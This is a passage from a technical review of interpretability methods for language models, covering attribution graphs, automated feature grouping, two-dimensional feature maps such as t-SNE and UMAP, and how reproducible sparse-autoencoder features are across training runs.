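They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" group and activated the California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why changing the state gives the right new capital.

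The changes in the model's answers are more informative than those in other features, because the intervention fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so its effects on features before that layer match the graph's direct connections by design. Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups before running the tests, which reduces the risk of fitting the groups to the results. However, they inhibited features by pushing them to negative values, which never occur in normal use. They also changed whole groups at once, so the tests don't show that every feature in a group belongs there.

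### What the replacement model leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason is that a graph takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because it copied the name from earlier in the text, but not why the model attended to that name.

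Error nodes can also hide important steps. When a request to write malware was deliberately misspelled, almost all the nodes on the misspelled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led to the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features, although it can matter that a feature is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features that represent being unable to answer, and the graph would not show the suppressed features by default.

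Even an accurate replacement model may reach the same result as the real model by different steps. On one prompt about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders showed a seven-step path through Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The simpler graph is easier to read but does not show any repeated reinforcement in the real model. When Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the replacement and the real model, the effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over many layers.

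A graph also explains only one prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by five research organisations with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, calls attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. The review also says that transcoders can split curved shapes into many separate features. For example, other work suggests that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, but the graphs show separate features for particular combinations of numbers.

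### Open tools and attention

In May 2025, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released the method as an open library, circuit-tracer (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). It works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Hanna and colleagues report that earlier open tools reached only 2 billion. A user supplies one prompt and a model with trained transcoders. The library computes and prunes the graph, shows a dashboard for each feature, and lets the user group features into supernodes. The user can then change a feature's activation to test an explanation. Neuronpedia offers the same functions in a browser, including steering whole supernodes. Its users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the 2025 review.

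Several groups have since worked on the missing explanation of attention. Each attention head gives every pair of tokens a score that determines how much information moves between them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split this score into contributions from pairs of SAE features. Leaving out the bias and error terms, the score is

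$$\sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j$$

where $x_q$ is the activation at the token that receives the information, $x_k$ is the activation at the token that supplies it, and $W_{QK}$ holds the head's weights. In the Aunt Sally example, heads looked for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" in the relevant heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

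This explains the score for one pair of tokens, but a head's attention to a token also depends on the scores of the other tokens in the text. A full explanation would need to show why those scores were lower, and Kamath and colleagues cannot yet find the important negative effects automatically. They also used residual stream SAEs instead of transcoders, so the calculation through MLP layers is no longer linear.

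In April 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs that include attention for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The OpenMOSS team developed the method, which replaces attention layers with sparse units and MLPs with transcoders. Selecting one of the sparse attention units shows which features, and pairs of features, made it move information from one token to another.

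### Automating the groups

Grouping the features by hand can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) describes one way to automate this, which is to give each feature a role and a name, then group features that match in both. The roles and names are based on how features respond to extra prompts related to the original one. A feature that consistently fires most strongly on "Texas" is named "Texas", while one that fires just before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)". To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo swap one entity for another and compare the result with that of changing the most influential features regardless of their names, because changing any sufficiently influential features might alter the answer.

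Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group units by their role on a set of prompts instead. They used neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the method also works for features. Each neuron gets two profiles, one showing how much each prompt token contributed to its activation and one showing how much it raised or lowered each likely output. For each prompt, they compute the cosine similarity of two neurons on both profiles, set negative values to zero, and take the harmonic mean:

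$$S = \frac{2\,S_{\text{in}}\,S_{\text{out}}}{S_{\text{in}} + S_{\text{out}}}$$

They then average $S$ over the prompts where both neurons appear and run spectral clustering. The harmonic mean is low unless both similarities are high. Two neurons that respond to the same words (input similarity 0.9) but have very different effects (output similarity 0.1) score only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to "Dallas" and promote "Austin" therefore tend to fall into different clusters from those that respond to "Dallas" and suppress "Austin".

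On the Dallas prompt, Llama answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a cluster for capital cities changed the top answer to "Texas", and ablating one for Dallas and Texas lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%. Ablating most of the other clusters one at a time had little effect. The clusters were also not clearly separated, with an average silhouette score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. Arora and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand, using 64 for the questions about capitals and 20 for a set of prompts about medical advice.

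A simpler approach is to let a language model group the features by their labels. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini label the features in graphs for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini then grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the others to groups in batches, and revised the groups. This cost about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

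They tested the method on 100 questions that, like the Dallas one, require an intermediate step. Half involved a US state and half a country. The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed features for that step that were in the graph, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

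Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. A language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten labels belonged to a feature in that group. It succeeded 81% of the time for the automatic groups made from the top 50 features and 67% for the human groups. This test favours the automatic method because that method used labels to form its groups. When the model had to recognise texts that activate the features, it scored 82% for both kinds of group.

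Neither test shows whether the features in a group play the same role in the computation. The method ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections in the graph. On arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to show the known structure. The method also depends on good labels, so it would have had trouble with the Spain components that Deng and colleagues found.

Even so, low-effort grouping makes it practical to search for unexpected behaviour. Patel and colleagues made graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, used another language model to choose ten for review, and found two of them interesting. One passage ended "the highway begins to follow the North", and the model's next word was "Fork". Several groups of features about rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which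 suggests that it was representing the river before naming it.

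## Drawing a map of a whole dictionary

A map of a dictionary shows all of its features, whereas an attribution graph covers only those that matter on one prompt. Each feature is a point on a plane, and similar features should be close together. This lets a researcher look over a dictionary before knowing what to search for. But feature directions lie in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and the plane has only two, so some similar features will end up far apart, or dissimilar ones close together.

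### From many dimensions to two

Most feature maps use one of two layout algorithms, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) or UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Both find each point's neighbours in the original space, then move the points around the plane until they have roughly the same neighbours there.

t-SNE starts by turning distances into probabilities. As Bergam, Snoeck and Verma explain in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), the probability that point $i$ would pick point $j$ as a neighbour is

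$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm sets each width $\sigma_i$ to match it. Averaging $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$, and scaling the results to add up to 1, gives one value $p_{ij}$ per pair. On the plane, where the points have positions $y_i$, the corresponding value $q_{ij}$ is proportional to $1/(1+\|y_i - y_j\|^2)$. t-SNE moves the points to make this sum small:

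$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Two close neighbours that end up far apart add a lot to the sum, but points that were never neighbours have a $p_{ij}$ near zero, so their own term is tiny wherever they end up.

UMAP gives each point links to its $k$ nearest neighbours. Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues (2021), in *HUMAP*, write the strength of a link as

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

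where $d$ is the distance and $\rho_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The algorithm chooses $\sigma_i$ so that a point's strengths add up to $\log_2 k$, then combines the two values for each pair as $w_{ij} + w_{ji} - w_{ij}w_{ji}$. The nearest neighbour always gets a strength of 1, however far away it is. A feature whose closest relative has a cosine similarity of 0.05 therefore gets as strong a link to it as a feature whose closest relative has 0.9.

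de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 authors, compare both algorithms to physical systems in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel. UMAP has the stronger attraction, so its clusters are more compact. On 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, UMAP separated the broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries.

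### Reading sizes, distances and neighbours

The area of a cluster on such a map means little. Each point has its own $\sigma_i$, so a tight family of features and a loose one can take up similar amounts of space. The distance between two clusters is also unreliable, because once all the $p_{ij}$ between them are close to zero, the t-SNE objective does little to favour one distance over another. Even so, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret the distances between clusters.

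t-SNE can draw a clear gap between clusters that are barely separated in the data. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, so the map stays the same. Rescaling every distance doesn't change the map either, because $\sigma_i$ scales with them. For decoder directions of length one, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$. If every cosine shrank to a hundredth of its value, the squared distances would become $0.01(2 - 2\cos\theta) + 1.98$, and t-SNE would draw the same map. A family with cosines of 0.6 can therefore look exactly like one with cosines of 0.006. Bergam and colleagues prove that a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters.

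In that example the order of the neighbours is still right. Maps become less trustworthy when nearly all the distances are equal. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equally distant points and changed the distances by about 1%. Different small changes gave strikingly different plots, with both t-SNE and UMAP. Decoder directions are also close to equally distant. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so their squared distance is within about 2% of 2. Features with a close neighbour still stand out, but the placement of the others may be mostly noise. These others could be the majority, since HDBSCAN found no dense neighbourhood for more than 90% of the features it was run on in that model.

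A flat map also has too little room to keep every feature closest to its true nearest neighbour. Suppose 20 specific features are at right angles to one another and all have the same general feature as their nearest neighbour, which is easy in 2,304 dimensions. On a plane, at most six points can share a nearest neighbour. With seven, two of them would be less than 60 degrees apart as seen from the shared point, so the farther of the two would be closer to the other than to the shared point. At least 14 of the 20 features must therefore have the wrong nearest neighbour on the map. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that in many cases no algorithm can preserve neighbourhoods in a fixed number of dimensions.

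Isolated features are hard to spot too, because t-SNE cannot place one point very far from all the rest. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, and t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the ordinary ones. Principal component analysis (PCA), which plots the two directions of greatest variation, kept most of the fraudulent records apart. PCA usually preserves long distances better, but it can hide local structure. In the Wikipedia example, its two directions captured less than 7% of the variation, and the plot showed little clear structure.

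### Overplotting and other checks

Overplotting means that points cover one another. On a map 800 pixels square, 16,384 dots five pixels wide would fill half the area if none overlapped. With 262,144 features, the dots would need eight times the map's area. De Bodt and colleagues recommend smaller, more transparent points and a random drawing order, so that a large group doesn't hide a small one.

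To look for false neighbourhoods, one can compare each feature's neighbours before and after the projection:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k(i) \cap M_k(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of feature $i$'s $k$ nearest neighbours in the original space, and $M_k(i)$ is the same set on the map. De Bodt and colleagues use $k = 10$. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, a random layout would keep about 0.06% of the neighbours. A map that kept 30% would be about 500 times better, but on average seven of the ten features nearest to a point on the map would not be among its ten nearest in the original space. Colouring each point by the share of its neighbours that the map keeps shows which regions are more reliable.

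A second check is to redraw the map with a different number of neighbours, a different starting layout, the other algorithm or a few features removed, and to rely only on groups that appear in every version. Bergam and colleagues added one point at the centre of two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE no longer showed the clusters. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point, but several points could change its clusters considerably. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running a clustering algorithm on the two-dimensional positions, because the algorithm would pick up the map's distortions. The clusters should come from the original vectors, with the map used only to display them.

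### Directions, activations or labels

These checks don't show whether the original vectors were the right ones to map. Feature maps plot decoder directions, activation patterns, or text embeddings of the feature labels (vectors that represent each label's meaning).

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses UMAP to map decoder directions from models that detect suicidal thoughts in text and see whether features for similar psychological topics lie together. It treats the result as exploratory. Such a map needs no labels or text, but it may show little. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which studies models of gene activity in single cells, found only a shapeless cloud. It attributes this to the directions being almost at right angles to each other, with an average cosine of 0.0007.

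That average does not rule out groups of similar features. If a dictionary of 16,384 features consisted entirely of groups of ten, with cosines of 0.6 within each group and 0 elsewhere, the average cosine would be only 0.0003. The better evidence against such groups is that UMAP showed no separate clusters.

The single-cell study then mapped co-activation with a force-directed layout, in which linked features attract each other and all features repel each other. It drew only the links inside each module (a group of features that fire together), so the modules would look separate even if many links ran between them. Like co-activation clusters, such a map depends on the choice of text and window.

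The study made a third map from biological annotations, which is similar to mapping labels. A map of labels shows which descriptions are alike. It is the easiest kind to read because neighbouring points have related names, but the names also determine where the points go. Two features with the vague label "technical terms" will be neighbours even if they have nothing else in common. So a map could preserve every neighbour among the descriptions and still be wrong about the features. A map of labels may also differ from a map of directions, since Zhang and Wang found only a moderate correlation between the two kinds of similarity.

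### Concept Explorer

Concept Explorer is a tool for browsing a map of feature labels. Marcílio-Jr and Eler demonstrated it in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (March 2026) on 36,864 features from layer 27 of SmolLM2, a small open model. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the model and collected the 16 contexts that activated each feature most strongly. GPT-5 mini wrote a label for each feature from these contexts, and an embedding model turned the label into a vector. The tool uses only these vectors to lay out the map.

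Concept Explorer uses HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP, to avoid showing all the points at once. HUMAP links each point to its neighbours as UMAP does, then starts random walks along the links. The points where the most walks end become landmarks, which form the next level up. Two landmarks count as similar if the regions around them overlap. Repeating these steps gives a short overview, and selecting a landmark shows the points it represents.

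HUMAP starts each detailed layout from the positions in the overview and lets those points move only slightly, so readers don't lose their place. Marcílio-Jr and colleagues found that this makes the full layout less accurate. HUMAP also kept fewer near neighbours than a competing method on some of their test data.

The overview of SmolLM2 has several separate groups, which Marcílio-Jr and Eler coloured and named by hand. One group is punctuation, which at the next level down includes a feature for full stops and ellipses and another for a wider range of sentence boundaries. A smaller region within this group has features for dashes and for the boundaries of lists. A search for "punctuation" would probably find some of these features, but the map also shows how the descriptions divide into smaller groups.

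In another group, "Markers", most of GPT-5 mini's labels almost certainly describe the markup in its own prompt. The prompt marked each activating token with double angle brackets, and at least 16 of the 21 labels that Marcílio-Jr and Eler list for this group describe tokens in double angle brackets. According to one label, the feature fires whatever the bracketed word is, with "un", "cold" and "Climate" among the examples. The layout then put these features together because their labels shared the mistake, and the case study presents placeholder markers as one of the subgroups that the tool revealed. Labelling the features again with a different marker would be a simple test, since a group created by the brackets should break up.

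The map made a systematic labelling error easy to see because it placed more than a dozen similar labels side by side. De Bodt and colleagues consider this kind of quality control one of the main uses of two-dimensional maps.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler also suggest using the map to find rare concepts, by looking for points far from any dense group and for landmarks that represent few features. These signs can identify an unusual description, but they don't measure how often the feature fires. For example, a feature for one rare Java command could have many neighbours with labels about programming. Activation density measures rarity directly and would be easy to add as a colour.

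The evidence for Concept Explorer is a case study by its developers. They did not test it with other users or compare it with searching a list of labels, so their claim that it finds concepts existing methods miss is untested.

### Tools for narrower tasks

Three other tools are for users who start with a more specific question. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAE Semantic Explorer, which compares concepts that the user has chosen. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) helps users find and test features for a single concept. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, September 2026) presented SAEfarer, which searches for features related to a text classifier's errors.

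| Tool | Overview | Step to a single feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAE Semantic Explorer | UMAP of feature vectors beside a network of small neighbourhoods | Click a point or node to see its label, its nearest features and a link to Neuronpedia |
| ConceptViz | UMAP of label embeddings, with named clusters at three levels of detail | Click a point for its dashboard, then test it on new text or by steering |
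| SAEfarer | Ranked table, with no map | Click a row to see examples and the classifier's results on them |

Yan and colleagues argue that mapping every feature is not worthwhile when many are of poor quality. Their tool shows only features whose labels match a set of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday objects in 53 categories, and positions them using the features' own vectors. They used it on dictionaries of about 65,000 features for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B.

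The network beside the UMAP plot was made with ball mapper. This method covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space, draws each ball as a node, and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. In one example, two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space and shared a node, but UMAP had separated them. Another node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, which connected food with animals. Longer paths through the network can also be misleading, because a chain of overlapping balls may connect features that have little in common. Yan and colleagues followed one such path from computer science to mathematics.

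Their UMAP plots seemed to show everyday concepts splitting into two large clusters in the middle layers and merging again later. They interpret this as the model first specialising and then integrating its concepts. The ball mapper view instead showed many small clusters in the middle layers, so the count of two may be an artefact of the UMAP projection. All of their results are selected examples, and they did not run a user study.

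ConceptViz is better at correcting labels. In one example, a user searched for "plant" and found a feature in layer 4 labelled as references to plants. The tool compares how strongly each text activates the feature with how well the text matches the label. One text, in which "plant" meant a factory, activated the feature strongly but matched the label poorly. The feature was responding at least partly to the word itself, which its position on the map could not have shown.

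In a second example, the user looked for features that fired on names such as Superman and Batman, and found three besides the original superhero feature. The map placed these three in clusters named "technical", "medical" and "scientific". One had no clear meaning. Another, close to the superhero feature on the map, responded to film franchises, including Harry Potter, but not to Hercules. The map helped the user decide where to look, and tests on new text showed how this feature differed from the superhero feature.

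Li, Wen and colleagues also asked 12 computer science students to try ConceptViz. On average, the students rated its map 4.50 out of 5 for helping them understand how features are distributed, and every average rating was between 4.33 and 4.67. One student complained that the map sometimes separated relevant and irrelevant features poorly. The study did not compare ConceptViz with another tool or check whether the students' conclusions were correct, so it does not show that the tool made them more accurate.

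SAEfarer lists features in a ranked table instead of on a map. Kerrigan and colleagues tested it with a 6,144-feature SAE on a model that classifies news articles as world, sports, business, or science and technology. A user can rank features by, for example, the share of their activating articles that were about science and technology but classified as business. This lets the user go straight to the features relevant to one kind of mistake, which may be scattered across a map. Error rates can mislead for rare features, since one that fired on only two articles, both misclassified, would have a rate of 100%, so the table also shows how often each feature fires.

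Five PhD students gave SAEfarer an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". Some wanted to see groups of features that fire together, and one wanted to know which of those groups were associated with errors. A co-activation map coloured by error rate would show this. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show only correlation, so a feature that often appears in misclassified articles may not have contributed to the errors.

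### Choosing a map

A map of labels is the best starting point for finding out what subjects a dictionary covers, or for noticing something nobody had thought to search for. It is also a quick way to look for repeated labelling errors. Any region that a conclusion depends on needs checking against the texts that activate its features.

Decoder directions are more useful for finding features that have similar effects on the model, including the versions of a feature that has split. Because most directions are almost equally far apart, a plot of only the features with close neighbours will probably be clearer than a plot of the whole dictionary. A co-activation network is better for finding features involved in the same topic or task, provided that it is built from texts from the setting being studied.

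Some questions don't need a map. A ranked table is better for finding features associated with a particular error. A list of nearest neighbours in the original space shows which features are closest to a given one, without projection error.

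## Checking features and clusters against chance and retraining

Most of the clusters and maps described so far come from a single training run. An SAE starts from random weights, and a different seed can lead to different features, so a region of a map may exist only in one run. Researchers check for this by retraining with a different seed. A region can also look meaningful by chance, so they repeat the analysis on something random.

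### Retraining with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same text in the same order, so only the seed differed. The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so they used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features of the two SAEs one-to-one in the way that maximises total similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

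Two training runs on Pythia shared only 42% of their features. After seven more runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

Features without a match tended to be rarer and harder to label, but some had very good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its average cosine with its nearest partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A map of that dictionary would have lacked this feature, with no sign that it was missing.

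Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Features in two of these SAEs may therefore be similar partly because of the shared seed. The retrained copies in Gemma Scope 2 are better suited to this check.

### How often a feature comes back

Two runs show only whether a feature came back once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, and again only the seed differed. They took one run as the anchor and measured how often each of its features reappeared in the other 95:

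$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of the anchor's feature $i$, and $d_j^{(k)}$ is a direction from run $k$. The term in the sum is 1 if run $k$ has a direction close enough to feature $i$, and 0 otherwise. A match at 0.7 would almost never occur by chance, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.14.

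On average, two of these runs shared about three quarters of their features, a reappearance rate of about 0.75. This is well above the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but it comes from a different part of a different model, with a narrower dictionary and an easier criterion that ignores the encoder.

The average hides a split between two groups. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These shares depend on the type of SAE:

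| Type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |

ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible but reconstruct activations less well. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU dictionaries than between TopK ones.

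The labels of unstable features were mostly about spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word. Stable features more often had labels about phrases or meanings, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone 88% of the time, on a test with 50 of each.

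Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group matters by setting features to zero. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%). Together, four unstable features therefore fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature. Even so, removing the unstable features hardly changed the explained variance and only modestly affected GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable features harmed both much more.

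The test measures average performance on ordinary text, where a rare feature can make little difference even if it matters a lot when it fires. Its results are a good reason to give unstable features less weight in a general overview of a dictionary, but a weaker reason to ignore one that seems to represent a rare, dangerous behaviour.

### Different features in the same subspace

A feature can fail to reappear in a second training run even when both runs capture the same concept. Suppose a model represents a concept in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three features, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another might use 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two active features. But each direction in the first set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the second, a cosine of 0.5, so none of the features match at a threshold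 of 0.7. Both SAEs recover the plane, but the directions they use depend on the random seed. The same should happen with curved concepts, which an SAE can also cover in many ways.

Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. They made 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them in general positions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

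They found signs of the same thing in GPT-2. The unstable features from different runs lay mostly in the same part of the activation space. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features by their direction worked about as well on another.

But this part of the space is large. Unstable features took up about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions by one measure of effective dimension, compared with about 620 for stable features. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of the variance of directions spread evenly over all 768, so some overlap between runs is guaranteed. The classifier is better evidence because it had to separate unstable features from the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

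A group of features on a map may therefore be more reproducible than its members. Before dismissing an unstable feature, a researcher should check whether its neighbours in another run cover the same subspace.

One can also map a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues built one by pooling the features from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and training the result briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary, and its average label score rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The brief training made some of the features less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

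### Whether more training data helps

Some of the instability could come from training on too little text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of features in Gemma 2 2B dictionaries that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule.

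| Type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction needed far less data. With only 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAEs preserved Gemma's predictions almost as well as the reference did, with an average gap of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for labelling, probing and editing didn't consistently improve with more data either. No one could have told from any of these scores that a dictionary shared only 2% of its features with the reference.

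The study varies the amount of data rather than the seed, and the runs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features have the same index in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 features in each dictionary, this would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. Agreement between runs with different seeds could therefore be lower than the agreement reported in the table.

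Adding training data also helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased their training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. They prove that more data leads two runs to the same dictionary if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best dictionary. If several dictionaries are equally good, two runs can still learn different ones, however much text they use.

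### Features that are known in advance

A feature can reappear in every training run and still be wrong. For example, the sparsity penalty favours feature absorption, so a "begins with S" feature that misses "short" could be stable across runs. Checking whether an SAE finds the right features requires data whose true features are known.

The first half of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes such a test. The researchers made 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of features and L0. When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

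In a more realistic version, the true features ranged from very common to extremely rare, as they do in text. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of which were among the most common.

Finding 8% of the features could be enough to explain most of the variance because, with the frequencies in this test, the most common 8% account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for about 99%. The low recovery rates therefore matter less to someone interested in common concepts than to someone looking for rare ones. But explained variance is a poor way to choose between dictionaries, since it was the same for an SAE that found 43% of the features and for one that found 8%.

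The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text. On SynthSAEBench, where the artificial features are correlated, TopK again came closest to the true features. Its advantage disappeared on real activations in the tests described next.

### Partly random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some part stayed random. If the usual scores depend on having learned good features, they reasoned, the ordinary SAEs should do much better. They used three such controls:

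- In the **frozen decoder**, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value. Training can change only when each feature fires.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the **frozen encoder**, the encoder's weights stay random. Training sets the thresholds and the decoder directions.

The ordinary SAEs and the controls were all trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries 32 times the width of the residual stream. In the main comparison, at layer 12 of Gemma, the controls scored close to the ordinary SAE on labels (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). Probing measures how well the single best feature for a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Editing tests whether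 changing some of the features active on "Paris" can change the country the model associates with it without changing, say, the language.

These figures take the best control for each measure. The full results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160 are less even:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
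| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The scores should also be compared with a baseline of about 0.5. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, and an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on editing, because the editing score averages whether the intended fact changed (here 0) and whether the other facts stayed the same (here 1). The frozen decoder's editing score was above 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the ordinary SAE's. At the other two layers, the ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so ties there are not very informative.

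Across all layers and types, the ordinary SAEs significantly outperformed the controls in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But the gaps in probing are small enough to be worrying. The researchers point out that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance.

A simpler explanation for the close result on labels is that the encoder in the soft-frozen version trains normally. A label describes the texts on which a feature fires, and those depend on the encoder. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of the features in a BatchTopK dictionary had labels that scored above 0.7.

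### What the soft-frozen version can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder did best on editing, and it is also the least random of the three. A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it leaves a lot of room. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $t$ is some useful direction at right angles to it, training can reach

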